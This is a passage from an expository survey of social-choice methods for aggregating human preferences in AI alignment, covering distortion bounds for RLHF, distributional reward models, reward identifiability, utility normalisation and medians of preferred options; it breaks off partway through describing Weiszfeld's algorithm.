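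If people each answer two or more comparisons, a method could in principle use the pattern of each person's answers to find the special option. The bound still applies to any method that, given *m* options, has at most a 1/*m* probability of choosing one that loses every head-to-head majority vote. Most voting rules meet this condition because choosing such an option seems obviously wrong, but a small change to the group sizes makes the special option lose every vote while still having the highest welfare.

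A *maximal lottery* is a random choice among options that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any alternative. It therefore wins at least half against the option with the highest welfare, so its own welfare must be at least 1/D(η) of the maximum. The winner by Borda score only has to do well against the options in the comparisons. The proof for RLHF therefore loses a factor of D(η) twice, which is why the factor is squared.

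When people more reliably choose the option they value more, their choices reveal less about how strongly they prefer it, and the guarantee from these bounds gets worse. As η approaches 0, D(η) approaches 1, but detecting any difference between options then takes many more comparisons.

None of the bounds depends on the number of options. This is a considerable improvement on the older theory of distortion, which assumes that people make no mistakes and where even a randomised rule has a distortion that grows at least with the square root of the number of options. But it does not guarantee anything on a continuum, because the number of comparisons needed depends on how often the rarest option appears, and on a continuum a typical option never appears. Gölz and colleagues consider a finite set of responses to one prompt and set aside the problem of generalising to others.

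### The penalty for leaving the base model

Developers usually penalise a language model for moving too far from the base model during training. Gölz and colleagues model this penalty as a limit on the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models, and prove that the limit and the penalty produce equivalent policies. They compare each method with the best policy within the limit. *Nash learning from human feedback*, which adapts maximal lotteries to language models, still has a distortion of D(η) under this limit, but the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with η.

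The proof uses three options, *a*, *b* and *c*. For example, let η be 10, and suppose one person in 5,000 values *b* at 1 and the other two options at 0, while everyone else values *c* at 1, *a* at 0.1 and *b* at 0. Nearly all the comparisons involve *c*, because *a* and *b* each make up only one in 50,000 of the options drawn. *b* beats *c* about 2.5 times in 10,000, and *a* beats *c* about 2.2 times. *b* wins more often because a few people strongly prefer it, so the fit gives *b* a higher reward than *a*.

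This does no harm if the policy can choose *c*, which has the highest reward and the highest welfare. But suppose the base model produces *a* and *b* about half the time each and *c* almost never. Training within the limit can't make *c* common, but it can shift probability freely from *a* to *b*, and it does so even though *a* has a welfare of 0.1 and *b* has a welfare of 0.0002.

The example depends on a large mismatch between the options people compare and the options the base model produces. Gölz and colleagues do not know how bad RLHF can be when the two distributions are the same, a case that may be closer to practice. Halpern and colleagues cite a 2026 follow-up by Kazusato Oko, Nika Haghtalab and others, subtitled "RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner", so the exponential bound is probably not the final result on this question.

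The distortion of RLHF can be unbounded for any fixed η if the two options in a comparison are not drawn independently. Gölz and colleagues suggest this may be a problem for Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits a Bradley-Terry model to users' choices between responses from two anonymous language models. Chatbot Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often than others, so the two models in a pair are not drawn independently.

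### What richer answers add

Asking each person for slightly more can recover some of the missing information. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) study this in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* for sets of options that may be infinite. As in the earlier work by Ge's group on unanimity, a person's value for an option is a weighted sum of its features. The researchers assume that each person's vector of weights has length 1 and that, for any direction in the feature space, they can find two options that differ in that direction.

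Under these conditions, one comparison per person is enough to rank options by welfare. Suppose we ask each person about a pair whose features differ in a random direction *q*, and record *q* if they prefer the first option and −*q* if they prefer the second. The recorded vector always has a positive component along the person's weights, and its perpendicular components average to zero. Averaged over all possible directions, the record therefore points in the direction of the person's weights, and this average has the same length for everyone. Because all the weight vectors have length 1, the average record across people is proportional to the average weights, which determine the welfare ranking.

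This does not contradict the earlier impossibility results, because the assumption about length supplies the missing information. Under that assumption, two people can differ in how much they care about one feature, but not in how much they care overall. If some people do care more overall, the method ranks options by the wrong average.

One comparison per person still doesn't reveal how unequally people value an option. Suppose each option has two features. In one population, half the people give the features weights of (1, 0) and half give them (−1, 0). In another, half give them (0, 1) and half give them (0, −1). Apart from ties, every comparison splits both populations evenly. An option with features (1, 0) has a mean value of 0 in both populations, but in the first, half the people value it at 1 and half at −1, while everyone in the second values it at 0.

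We can tell the populations apart by asking each person a second question. If we ask about the directions (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), everyone in the first population gives the same answer twice, and everyone in the second gives opposite answers. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person identify the whole distribution of weights. The number of people required grows only polynomially with the number of features and the desired accuracy, and the result extends to people who answer with Bradley-Terry noise. One question per person is enough if people respond only when their preference is strong and everyone has about the same threshold for "strong".

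Halpern and colleagues report that Keertana Chidambaram, Karthik Seetharaman and Vasilis Syrgkanis reached similar conclusions for linear values and Bradley-Terry noise. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites the same work as an argument for ternary feedback, which involves three responses instead of two. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) raises the more basic question of whether an even split comes from lasting differences between people, from ties that a forced choice conceals, or from both.

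Choosing directions freely is probably the hardest condition to meet. For texts, it requires producing two responses whose embeddings differ in exactly the desired way. Ge and colleagues treat this as an engineering problem and describe their positive results as an upper limit on what comparisons can reveal.

Another possibility is to show each person three options and ask for the best. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) assume that people's values for a finite list of options follow a joint normal distribution. The distribution has a mean for each option and a covariance for each pair, which is positive when people who value one option highly tend to value the other highly too. Pairwise choices can't identify the covariances. For example, if all the means are equal, people split evenly on every pair, whatever the covariances are.

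Choices among three options can show whether people's values for them are correlated. Suppose A, B and C have equal means and equal spreads. If people's values for the three are independent, each is chosen a third of the time. If instead each person values A and B almost equally, and their value for C is independent of both, C is chosen about half the time and A and B about a quarter each. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that best-of-three choices identify all the means and covariances, except for a common scale and anything that raises or lowers all of a person's values by the same amount. The proof assumes that the values vary in every other way, so that no option's value is an exact combination of the others.

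Assuming that the gap in value between two options is normally distributed is a strong assumption, because it implies that the majority always prefers the option with the higher mean. This rules out the opening example, in which a large gap for 40% of people outweighs a small gap in the other direction for 60%. Best-of-three choices add information about who agrees with whom, but they can't reveal a minority with more at stake than the majority, because the assumption excludes that possibility.

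Response times are easier to collect, since software can record them while people answer ordinary comparisons. Halpern and colleagues cite two 2026 papers on using them to estimate preferences, both by Federico Echenique, Alireza Fallah and Michael Jordan, with Baihe Huang as a coauthor on one. If people take longer over close decisions, a quick answer suggests a strong preference. But it could also come from someone who reads fast or isn't paying attention, so this approach needs a reliable model of how strength of preference affects speed.

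### Fitting a spread of values to each option

Developers who have only anonymous comparisons can at least try to detect where people disagree. *Distributional preference learning*, which Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced in 2023, estimates a probability distribution of values for each option instead of a single score. The distribution represents variation caused by hidden context, such as who is answering, not uncertainty from a lack of data.

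In one version, a neural network takes an option *a* and returns a mean μ(*a*) and a standard deviation s(*a*). The model then sets the chance that *a* beats *b* at

Φ((μ(*a*) − μ(*b*)) / √(s(*a*)² + s(*b*)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Training maximises the probability of the recorded choices. A second version, the categorical one, gives each option a set of probabilities over evenly spaced values, so the distribution can have any shape.

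The fitted distributions also give an overall measure of hidden context, called *r*² as in regression. It equals the variance of the means across options divided by the sum of that variance and the average variance within an option. A low *r*² suggests that something missing from the data has a large effect on people's choices.

Siththaranjan and colleagues first tested the method on a continuum of options from 0 to 1. An option *a* below 0.8 is worth *a* to everyone. An option *a* of 0.8 or more is worth 2*a* to half the people and nothing to the rest. Every option's mean value is therefore *a*, so the best option for welfare is 1. The Borda score rises to about 0.9 just below 0.8, drops to 0.45 at 0.8, and reaches only 0.55 at 1. An ordinary fit closely followed the Borda score, so it favoured options just below 0.8. The distributional fits correctly showed a wide spread of values above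 0.8.

The second test used language models and a data set from the AI company Anthropic. Annotators had judged half the pairs of responses by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The combined data did not record which criterion applied to each pair, so the criterion was hidden context. The researchers also collected pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The jailbreak rate below is how often a reward model scored the harmful response higher. Helpfulness accuracy is how often it agreed with annotators about which of two ordinary responses was more helpful.

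| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and deviation | Combined | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and deviation, cautious | Combined | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Combined | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Combined | 13.4% | 66.2% |

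The cautious versions score a response by the 1st percentile of its distribution instead of its mean. This lowers the score of a response that is very helpful by one criterion and very bad by the other. Without this step, both distributional models did worse on jailbreaks than the standard one, so the improvement came from using the spread to penalise disputed responses. The researchers tested only how the reward models scored existing responses, and did not use the models to train a chatbot.

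The method detected the hidden criterion. The version with a mean and a standard deviation had an *r*² of 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the combination. The categorical version had 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41, respectively.

Detecting disagreement is easier than measuring how much each side has at stake. In the opening example with noise-free choices, A wins 60% of the comparisons, and the formula with Φ can match this only if A has the higher mean, whatever the two spreads are. The categorical version allows distributions of any shape, but both versions treat the values of two options as independent draws. If the true values were drawn independently, A would win only 36% of the time, so a fit that matches the 60% has to give the options values that differ from the true ones. Independent draws also can't represent the same people liking both options, although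 Cherapanamjeri and colleagues later showed that this could not be learned from pairwise choices anyway.

Later research has often tried to separate the disagreeing groups instead of describing their spread. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that sort annotators into clusters and fit a reward model to each cluster. Other methods they describe estimate an individual's reward from a few of that person's choices. Some of the same researchers fit a small set of reward models without clustering annotators, so that the models' combined choices match the population's win rates. These methods all produce several preference functions, and a system that must make one decision for everyone still needs a way to combine them.

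## Adding separately learned preference functions

Once each person has their own reward model, the obvious way to reach a single decision is to add up the models' values and choose the option with the highest total. Addition works on any option space, including a continuum, but as the thermostat example showed, the result depends on each function's arbitrary unit.

On a scale where Ana's ideal thermostat setting of 18 degrees is 0 and Ben's ideal of 22 degrees is 1, Ana values a setting *a* at −*a*² and Ben values it at −*k*(*a* − 1)². The sum is greatest at *a* = *k*/(1 + *k*), which is 0.50 when *k* is 1, 0.67 when *k* is 2 and 0.91 when *k* is 10, although each person behaves the same way in all three cases.

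*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) objects to summing reward functions because you can't tell from a person's actions whether their rewards have been doubled. In the paper's simulations, the policy with the highest total return almost ignored one person.

### What unlimited data would determine

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which reward functions remain possible given unlimited data of various kinds. They consider sequential problems, where a reward R(*s*, *a*, *s*′) depends on the current state, the action and the next state. The *return* of a sequence is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by γᵗ, where *t* is the number of steps ahead and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

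| Unlimited data | What remains open |
|---|---|
| Every optimal action in every state | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal |
| Noisy behaviour, with a known noise level | Shaping, and how the reward is divided among possible next states |
| Error-free comparisons of sequences | At least the unit |
| Bradley-Terry comparisons of sequences of any length, with a known noise level | Only the rewards of impossible transitions |
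| Choices between lotteries over complete sequences | The unit, some shaping, and the rewards of unreachable transitions |

*Shaping* adds γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to each reward, where Φ is any function of the state. When we add up the discounted rewards along an endless sequence, all the Φ terms cancel except −Φ(*s*₀), where *s*₀ is the starting state. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). They also showed that, apart from shaping and multiplication by a positive constant, no change to the rewards is guaranteed to preserve the best policy without further assumptions about the environment.

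Ambiguity does no harm if every reward function that fits the data gives the same answer in the intended use. By this test, shaping is harmless when we add reward functions in a single environment, because a shaping term in Ben's function also appears in the sum and changes every policy's return there by the same amount. But Φ can make single-step rewards as large as we like, so we can't put two people on a common scale by comparing the sizes of those rewards.

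The problem in the first row of the table is more serious. If all we know is that Ana always sets the thermostat to 0 and Ben always sets it to 1, then −|*a*| and −|*a* − 1| fit their behaviour as well as the squares do. With these functions, every setting from 0 to 1 has the same total. So optimal behaviour doesn't determine the shape of each function or its unit.

How a reward function divides reward among next states matters when the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. Behaviour reveals only the average of the two rewards, so rewards of 10 and −10 fit as well as 0 and 0. If the same action always leads to the first state in another building, one function assigns it 10 and the other assigns it 0. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever the transition probabilities differ, a function that fits the original data can assign any expected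 reward in the new environment. Watching people in several environments reduces this ambiguity, but it can't determine the reward function's unit, since multiplying the function by a positive constant doesn't change the best policy in any environment.

### Consistent answers look like strong preferences

According to the table, noisy comparisons can determine more than error-free ones, because how often a person makes mistakes reflects the gap in value between the options. But Skalse and colleagues assume that we know β, the precision of the person's choices. If we don't know β, a Bradley-Terry fit recovers only the product of β and the return.

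Suppose Ana chooses 0 over 1 in 73% of repeated questions, and Ben chooses 1 over 0 in 88%. If we know that the functions are quadratic, separate fits give −*a*² for Ana and −2(*a* − 1)² for Ben, and their sum is highest at a thermostat setting of 0.67. Ben may care twice as much as Ana, or he may care equally and read the questions more carefully. In the second case, he gets extra influence over the temperature because he read more carefully.

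If Ben never makes a mistake, the fitted *k* depends on the penalty for large scores or on when training stops. With a fixed penalty, *k* also grows with the number of questions he answers.

Questions about lotteries avoid the problem of noise, at least for someone who answers without error. With the quadratic function, Ben is indifferent between a guaranteed setting of 0.29 and a coin toss between 0 and 1. With −*k*|*a* − 1|, the guaranteed setting would be 0.5. We can therefore learn about the shape of his function from his answer. But the answer is the same for every *k*, so we cannot use it to compare his unit with Ana's.

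### Harsanyi's weighted sum

A person's *von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function* is a function whose expected value ranks lotteries as the person does. It exists if the person's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and it is unique except for the choice of unit and zero point. In the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi used such functions to argue for adding people's utilities.

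*A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* (Greaves, 2016) sets out the theorem. Everyone's ranking of lotteries and the collective ranking must satisfy the axioms. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everybody, it must be at least as good collectively, and strictly better if it is strictly better for somebody. The collective ranking then orders lotteries by the expected value of a sum of individual utility functions, with a suitable choice of unit for each person.

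If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the collective ranking must rank them equally. The collective value of a lottery therefore depends only on the list of people's expected utilities. Mixing two lotteries mixes these lists in the same proportions, and must also mix the collective values in those proportions. Only a weighted sum of the expected utilities, plus a constant, does this for every mixture.

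Ranking options by the expected product of people's utilities can contradict a preference they all share. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two people gets a utility of 1 and which gets 0, while a safe option gives each of them 0.1. The product is 0 however the coin lands and 0.01 for the safe option, so the safe option ranks higher. But both people prefer the coin toss, which gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5.

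The theorem does not determine the units. In the thermostat example, the sum satisfies Harsanyi's conditions for every positive *k*. Greaves accepts this objection and describes the conclusion as weighted utilitarianism. In Harsanyi's second argument, an impartial observer chooses between lotteries while facing an equal chance of being each member of society. The equal chances do not settle the weights, because the observer must still compare a gain in Ana's position with a gain in Ben's.

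The conditions are also open to dispute. Suppose Ana and Ben have equal claims to something only one of them can have. Tossing a coin may seem fairer than giving it to either of them outright, but no ranking by expected utility can place a lottery above every outcome it might produce. The economist Peter Diamond raised this objection in 1967. The theorem also assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to outcomes. When people disagree about both a policy's effects and what they want, a collective ranking may be unable to satisfy both the expected-utility axioms and the unanimity condition.

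Amartya Sen objected that a sum of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities need not be a sum of well-being. Suppose people rank lotteries by the expected square root of their well-being. Moving one person from 0 to 1 then adds as much utility as moving another from 1 to 4, although the second gain in well-being is three times as large. A sum of these utilities therefore gives more weight to gains for the worse off than a sum of well-being does. John Weymark later formalised this criticism.

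Harsanyi replied that he saw no point in using a different measure of welfare when his own would determine which policy to choose. Greaves defends him by arguing that, before decision theory, words such as "well-being" did not refer to one precise scale. If so, Harsanyi gave a vague term a definite meaning, and the dispute is about words. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) grants that a reply to the criticism by John Broome and Mathias Risse identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored.

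A person's choices between gambles reflect their attitude to risk as well as how much they value the outcomes. Someone who adds preference functions learned from such choices has to decide whether a person's attitude to risk should affect how much their gains count. Even after deciding this, they still have to choose how much weight to give each person's function.

### Without comparisons between people, Arrow's conclusion returns

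In 1970 Sen proved that cardinal information alone is not enough to avoid Arrow's impossibility result. If a collective ranking must satisfy Arrow's other conditions and stay the same when we change the unit or zero of any one person's function, there is a dictator.

The proof shows that the rule can use only people's orderings of the options, so Arrow's theorem applies. Under Arrow's last condition, the collective order of two options can depend only on people's values for those two. For each person who prefers one of them, we can change the unit and zero so that the preferred option is worth 1 and the other 0. This removes the size of that person's preference and leaves only its direction.

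We can avoid this result by directly judging how people's gains compare, which amounts to choosing *k*. We can also let other options affect the comparison. With at least three options, the ratio between two of a person's gaps is meaningful, and we can use it to set a unit.

### Scaling by range

The simplest way to set the unit is to give everyone's worst option a value of 0 and their best a value of 1. On the settings from 0 to 1, Ana's values span a range of 1 and Ben's a range of *k*. Dividing each person's values by their range removes *k*, so the sum is always highest at 0.50.

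Suppose *k* is 1 and we widen the set of options to [0, 3], which allows temperatures up to 30 degrees. Both people would rather have 1 than anything above it. But Ana's lowest value is now −9 and Ben's is −4, so the scaled sum is

−*a*²/9 − (*a* − 1)²/4,

up to a constant. It is greatest at 9/13, or 0.69. High temperatures are worse for Ana than for Ben, so they stretch her range further and make her differences between ordinary settings count for less. Widening the set only to [0, 2] would give 0.80, and widening it to [0, 10] would give 0.55. If the added settings are on the cold side instead, making the set [−2, 1], the result is 0.31. If the settings have no upper or lower limit, the ranges are infinite and the method can't start.

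For policies, Alamdari and colleagues describe how to scale returns so that each person's worst policy is worth 0 and their best is worth 1. This requires solving two ordinary planning problems per person. Shaping doesn't affect the result, because it changes all of a person's returns by the same amount. But the extremes of a learned function may lie where there is little data, and an error in either one changes the whole function's scale. Scaling also makes the outcome sensitive to small changes in a nearly indifferent person's preferences, because dividing by a small range magnifies those changes.

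Range scaling also favours people who sort options into two classes. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) gives an example with moral theories in place of people, since the problem of comparing units is formally the same. Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose values range from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. She could save her family by lying to a murderer at the door. Range scaling makes the lie as bad under the second theory as forcing ten billion people into lives of agony is under the first. Sophie would therefore have to tell the truth, even if her confidence in the second theory were far below 1%.

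### Scaling by variance

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively recommend scaling every function to have the same variance across the options, rather than the same range. Variance depends on all the values, so the highest and lowest have less effect on the scale. They offer two arguments that equal variance gives each function an equal say.

We can treat a function on *n* options as a point with *n* coordinates. A function that gives every option the same value lies on the line where all coordinates are equal, and adding it to a sum doesn't change how the options compare. We can therefore measure a function's influence by its distance from that line. Straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the function's values, so equal influence means equal variance. If we instead measure distance by the largest difference in any coordinate, equal influence means equal range,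 as in range scaling.

The second argument assumes we don't know how much weight each function will have in the sum. Adding a little weight to any function should then improve the chosen option by the same expected amount, measured by that function. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that only variance scaling has this property. If we count only how often the extra weight changes the choice, and not how much the change matters, we get a different method, which equalises the average absolute difference between two options.

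Both arguments assume finitely many options in each decision. On a continuum, variance is undefined until we choose a *measure*, which sets how much weight each region of the option space gets. With the weight spread evenly over [0, 3], the variance is 7.2 for Ana and 1.2 for Ben when *k* is 1, and the scaled sum is greatest at 0.71. If 99% of the weight is spread evenly over [0, 1] and 1% over the rest, the maximum moves to 0.62. What counts as an even spread also depends on how we describe the options. Spreading the weight evenly over values of *a*² instead of *a* puts the maximum at 0.68, and nothing about Ana or Ben determines which description to use.

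Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose using the decision-maker's prior probabilities of facing various options, which for a group requires one shared set of probabilities. They also recommend scaling each function once, across all the decisions that might arise, because rescaling for each decision creates cycles. For example, with only two options, range scaling gives each person's preferred option 1 and the other 0. Adding the values is then the same as taking a majority vote, which produces a cycle in Condorcet's example.

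Scaling once also allows a particular decision to matter more to one person than to another, but it doesn't allow one person to have more at stake overall. This may be a fair way to share influence, but it isn't evidence that people's stakes are equal. Ge, Halpern and colleagues made a similar assumption when they gave everyone's vector of feature weights a length of 1. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, this is equivalent to giving everyone's preference function the same variance.

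### The Nash product and its fallback point

In 1950 John Nash proposed a solution to bargaining problems that needs no common unit. It requires a *fallback point*, meaning what happens if people fail to agree. Among the options that everyone prefers to the fallback *d*, the solution is the one that maximises

(u₁(*a*) − u₁(*d*)) · (u₂(*a*) − u₂(*d*)),

with one factor for each person. Doubling one person's function doubles the product for every option, and adding a constant to it changes nothing.

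Suppose the thermostat will stay at 2, or 26 degrees, if Ana and Ben don't agree. The product is then *k* · (4 − *a*²) · *a*(2 − *a*), which is greatest at *a* = 0.78 for any *k*. If the fallback is −1, or 14 degrees, the result is 0.22. The product favours the person who loses less without an agreement. Adding settings changes the result only if a new one has a higher product, which is an advantage over range scaling.

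The Nash product still implies a weighting. A sum with *k* equal to about 3.56 would also choose 0.78, so the fallback in effect sets *k*. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an online post on combining moral theories, calls this a collective normalisation. The implied weights depend on everyone's functions together, whereas range and variance scaling treat each function separately.

A learned reward model has no built-in fallback point, and leaving the fallback out of the Nash product can produce absurd results. Maximising the product of −*a*² and −(*a* − 1)² on [0, 3] selects 3, the worst setting for both people, because the product of two large negative numbers is large and positive. Shifting the functions to make them positive avoids this, but the result then depends on the shift. Alamdari and colleagues note that methods that directly maximise the Nash product of returns are not invariant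 to such shifts. Using each person's worst option as the fallback makes the result depend on the option set again. With *k* equal to 1, the selected setting moves from 0.50 on [0, 1] to 0.69 on [0, 3], as it did under range scaling.

The current situation is another natural fallback, but using it favors people who already benefit from it. A new system may have no current policy, and whoever defines the fallback then influences the outcome as much as someone who chooses *k*.

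### A common scale from partial scores

All these methods assume that we know each person's values across the whole option space, but people usually give direct evidence about only a small part of it. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem for a finite list of options, where each voter scores only some of them and uses their own unit and zero.

In an example from Allouah and colleagues, all voters value four options at −2, −1, 1 and 2. Half the voters score the first three as −3, −2 and 0, and the other half score the last three as 0, 4 and 6. Scaling each voter's scores to run from 0 to 1 gives 0, 1/3 and 1 for the first group, and 0, 2/3 and 1 for the second. The groups now disagree about the second and third options, even though their underlying preferences are identical. Allouah and colleagues prove that, under reasonable conditions, no method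 that scales each voter separately can always recover unanimous preferences from partial scores.

Their algorithm, Mehestan, uses the options that voters have in common:

1. Scale each voter's scores to run from 0 to 1.
2. For each pair of voters, compare the gaps between options that both scored, and use the average ratios to adjust each voter's unit.
3. Compare their adjusted scores for the shared options, and use the average differences to shift each voter's zero.
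4. Combine the scores for each option with a median that includes a penalty for moving away from 0.

In the example, both groups have a gap of 2/3 between the second and third options, so the algorithm doesn't need to change either group's unit. The first group's scores for those options are 1/3 higher than the second group's, so the algorithm lowers all of the first group's scores by 1/6 and raises all of the second group's by the same amount. The combined scores are −1/6, 1/6, 5/6 and 7/6, which have the same relative gaps as the original values.

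The averages in the second and third steps limit extreme inputs, and the penalty in the fourth step limits the effect of a lone voter. Together they prevent any voter from moving an option's score by more than a chosen amount *L*. With an ordinary mean or median, the only voter to score an option can give it any value.

If everyone shares the same preferences, the algorithm recovers them once enough people have scored each option. Every pair of voters must also have at least two options in common that each of them scored differently. A sufficient number of voters per option is

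(8/*L*) · (largest gap / smallest nonzero gap)²,

where the gaps are between the true values of options. In the four-option example, the ratio is 4, so if *L* is 0.1, the formula gives 1,280. On a continuum, a continuous function that is not constant has nonzero gaps as small as we like, so no finite number of voters meets this condition.

Scoring a finite sample of options with everyone's learned functions would make the algorithm usable, but it would still have a problem when people disagree. On [0, 3], Ben is indifferent between two settings at equal distances on either side of 1, while Ana is not. For pairs between which Ben is almost indifferent, the ratio of the gap between Ana's scores to the gap between his is extremely large. As the sample becomes denser, the average ratio would grow without limit if the algorithm did not cap extreme inputs. The algorithm's second step treats every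 difference in gaps as a difference in units, which is correct only when people's underlying preferences agree.

Allouah and colleagues tested Mehestan on simulated data with 150 voters and 300 options. It recovered the true scores well when voters had scored enough options, whereas scaling each voter's scores separately and taking medians did not, even when voters had scored more options. When voters had scored the fewest options, Mehestan did worse than that simpler method, probably because too few voters had options in common. A limit of *L* = 0.1 reduced accuracy only slightly when everyone was honest and helped considerably when some voters submitted random scores. But all the honest voters had the same underlying preferences, so the tests measure how well Mehestan corrects for different ways of using a scale, not how it weighs people who want different things.

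## Averages and medians of preferred actions

Adding preference functions requires choosing a unit for each person. We can avoid this by combining only people's favourite options. Ben's favourite thermostat setting is 1 for any value of *k*, so the average of his favourite and Ana's is always 0.5.

But an average of favourites can be a terrible choice. Suppose two drivers share control of a car heading for an obstacle in the middle of the road. One prefers to pass it on the left, at position −1, and the other on the right, at +1. The average is 0, where the car hits the obstacle. Either driver would much rather pass on the other's side than crash, but we can't learn that from their favourites alone.

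### When averaging is safe

One guarantee needs two conditions. The option space must be *convex*, meaning that every point on the straight line between two options is also an option. Each preference function must be *concave*, meaning that between any two options its graph never dips below the straight line joining their values. Jensen's inequality then says that, for favourites a₁ to aₙ and any person *i*,

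uᵢ((a₁ + … + aₙ)/n) ≥ (uᵢ(a₁) + … + uᵢ(aₙ))/n.

The right side is what person *i* would get on average if we picked someone at random and used that person's favourite. In the thermostat example, Ana gets −0.25 from the average setting and −0.5 from the random pick. Ben gets −0.25*k* and −0.5*k*, so he also does better with the average setting for every *k*. The guarantee therefore holds without comparing the size of different people's gains.

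The drivers' utility functions are not concave. If a driver values their own side at 1, the other side at 0.8 and the obstacle at −100, an equal-chance draw between the two sides is worth 0.9 to that driver, while the average of the two, which hits the obstacle, is worth −100.

Concavity is a cardinal property of a utility function. The functions −*a*² and −√|*a*| rank all temperatures in the same order, but with the second one Ana gets −0.71 from the average and −0.5 from the draw, so she would prefer the draw. We can't determine which function is hers from error-free comparisons between temperatures.

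Even with concave functions, everyone may prefer some other option to the average. Suppose Ana and Ben now choose a temperature *x* and a brightness *y* for a room. Ana's favourite is (0, 0) and Ben's is (1, 1), but Ana cares mostly about brightness and Ben mostly about temperature:

- Ana's function is −(*x*² + 9*y*²).
- Ben's function is −(9(*x* − 1)² + (*y* − 1)²).

The average, (0.5, 0.5), is worth −2.5 to each of them, which is better than the −5 each would get from the draw, as Jensen's inequality implies. But (0.9, 0.1) is better still, at −0.9 for each, because it gives each person nearly what they want on the dimension they care about.

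The average is Pareto efficient if everyone prefers options closer to their favourite in Euclidean distance. For any option *a*, the sum of squared distances from *a* to the *n* favourites equals the same sum for the average, plus *n* times the squared distance from *a* to the average. Any other option therefore has a larger sum than the average, so it is farther from at least one person's favourite. This argument uses only how people rank options, so it doesn't need concavity. It also works if people weight some dimensions more than others, as long as everyone uses the same weights, which Ana and Ben don't.

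### How learned functions break these conditions

A neural network trained on comparisons has no built-in tendency to be concave, and its value can rise and fall many times along a line. The option space may not be convex either, since there is no text halfway between two answers to a question. We could average their embeddings, but the result need not correspond to any text.

Linear reward models are concave, but the average of people's favourite options can still be inefficient. Suppose the options are the points within distance 1 of the origin, and two people's reward functions have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their favourites are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The average, (0.5, 0.5), is worth 0.5 to each, but both would prefer (0.71, 0.71), which is worth 0.71 to each.

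The favourites may also be wrong, since a search for the best option can pick one that the learned function overestimates. One such error can move the average a long way. If a person likes a wide range of options almost equally, small errors in the fit can determine which one is picked as the favourite.

### The median on a line

The median is less sensitive than the average to extreme favourites. When options lie on a line, it also needs a weaker condition. Preferences must be *single-peaked*, meaning that each person likes an option less the farther it lies from their favourite in either direction. Preferences can be asymmetric, as when someone dislikes heat more than cold, and the utility function need not be concave.

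With an odd number of people, the median favourite is then a Condorcet winner. Everyone whose favourite is at the median or to its left prefers the median to any option on its right, and those people are a majority. The same argument works for options on its left. Nobody gains by exaggerating when the median is chosen, although people can when the average is chosen.

The median doesn't depend on how we number the points on the line. If three people's favourite settings are 0, 0.4 and 1, the median is 0.4, and taking the median of the squares selects the same setting. The average is 0.47, but averaging the squares and taking the square root gives 0.62.

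The drivers' preferences are not single-peaked, because each driver likes both sides better than the middle. But if a third driver who prefers the right joins, the median of −1, 1 and 1 is 1, which avoids the obstacle, while the average is 0.33. The median of an odd number of favourites on a line is always somebody's favourite, but with an even number this is true only if we choose one of the two middle favourites instead of their midpoint.

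### Three favourites in three dimensions

Points in several dimensions have no single order from low to high, so they have no obvious middle point. The simplest way to extend the median to them is the *coordinate-wise median*, which takes the median of each coordinate separately.

Suppose three people's favourites are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each coordinate has the values 1, 0 and 0, so the coordinate-wise median is the origin, at distance 1 from every favourite. The average, or centroid, is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), at distance √(2/3), or about 0.82, from every favourite. If people prefer options closer to their favourites, all three prefer the centroid to the median.

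This can't happen in two dimensions with an odd number of people. Suppose everybody preferred some point above and to the right of the coordinate-wise median. Each person's favourite would then have to lie above the median or to its right. But fewer than half of the favourites lie above it and fewer than half lie to its right, so at least one does neither. In three dimensions, three minorities can together include everyone, as in the example.

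The result also depends on how people measure distance. If they add up the differences in each coordinate, the origin is still at distance 1 from each favourite, but the centroid is at distance 4/3, so everyone prefers the origin. The coordinate-wise median minimises the total of these distances, so it is Pareto efficient for such people. It therefore suits dimensions that people judge separately, such as the budgets of unrelated departments. It is harder to justify for embeddings, because their axes are usually arbitrary and rotating them can change the median.

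### The geometric median

The *geometric median* is the point with the smallest total Euclidean distance to the favourites. It is Pareto efficient if people prefer options closer to their favourites, since a point closer to one favourite and no farther from the others would have a smaller total. For the three favourites above, the geometric median is the centroid.

There is generally no simple formula for it, but the problem is convex and a computer can solve it quickly. Endre Weiszfeld published a standard method in 1937:

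1. Start from the average of the favourites.
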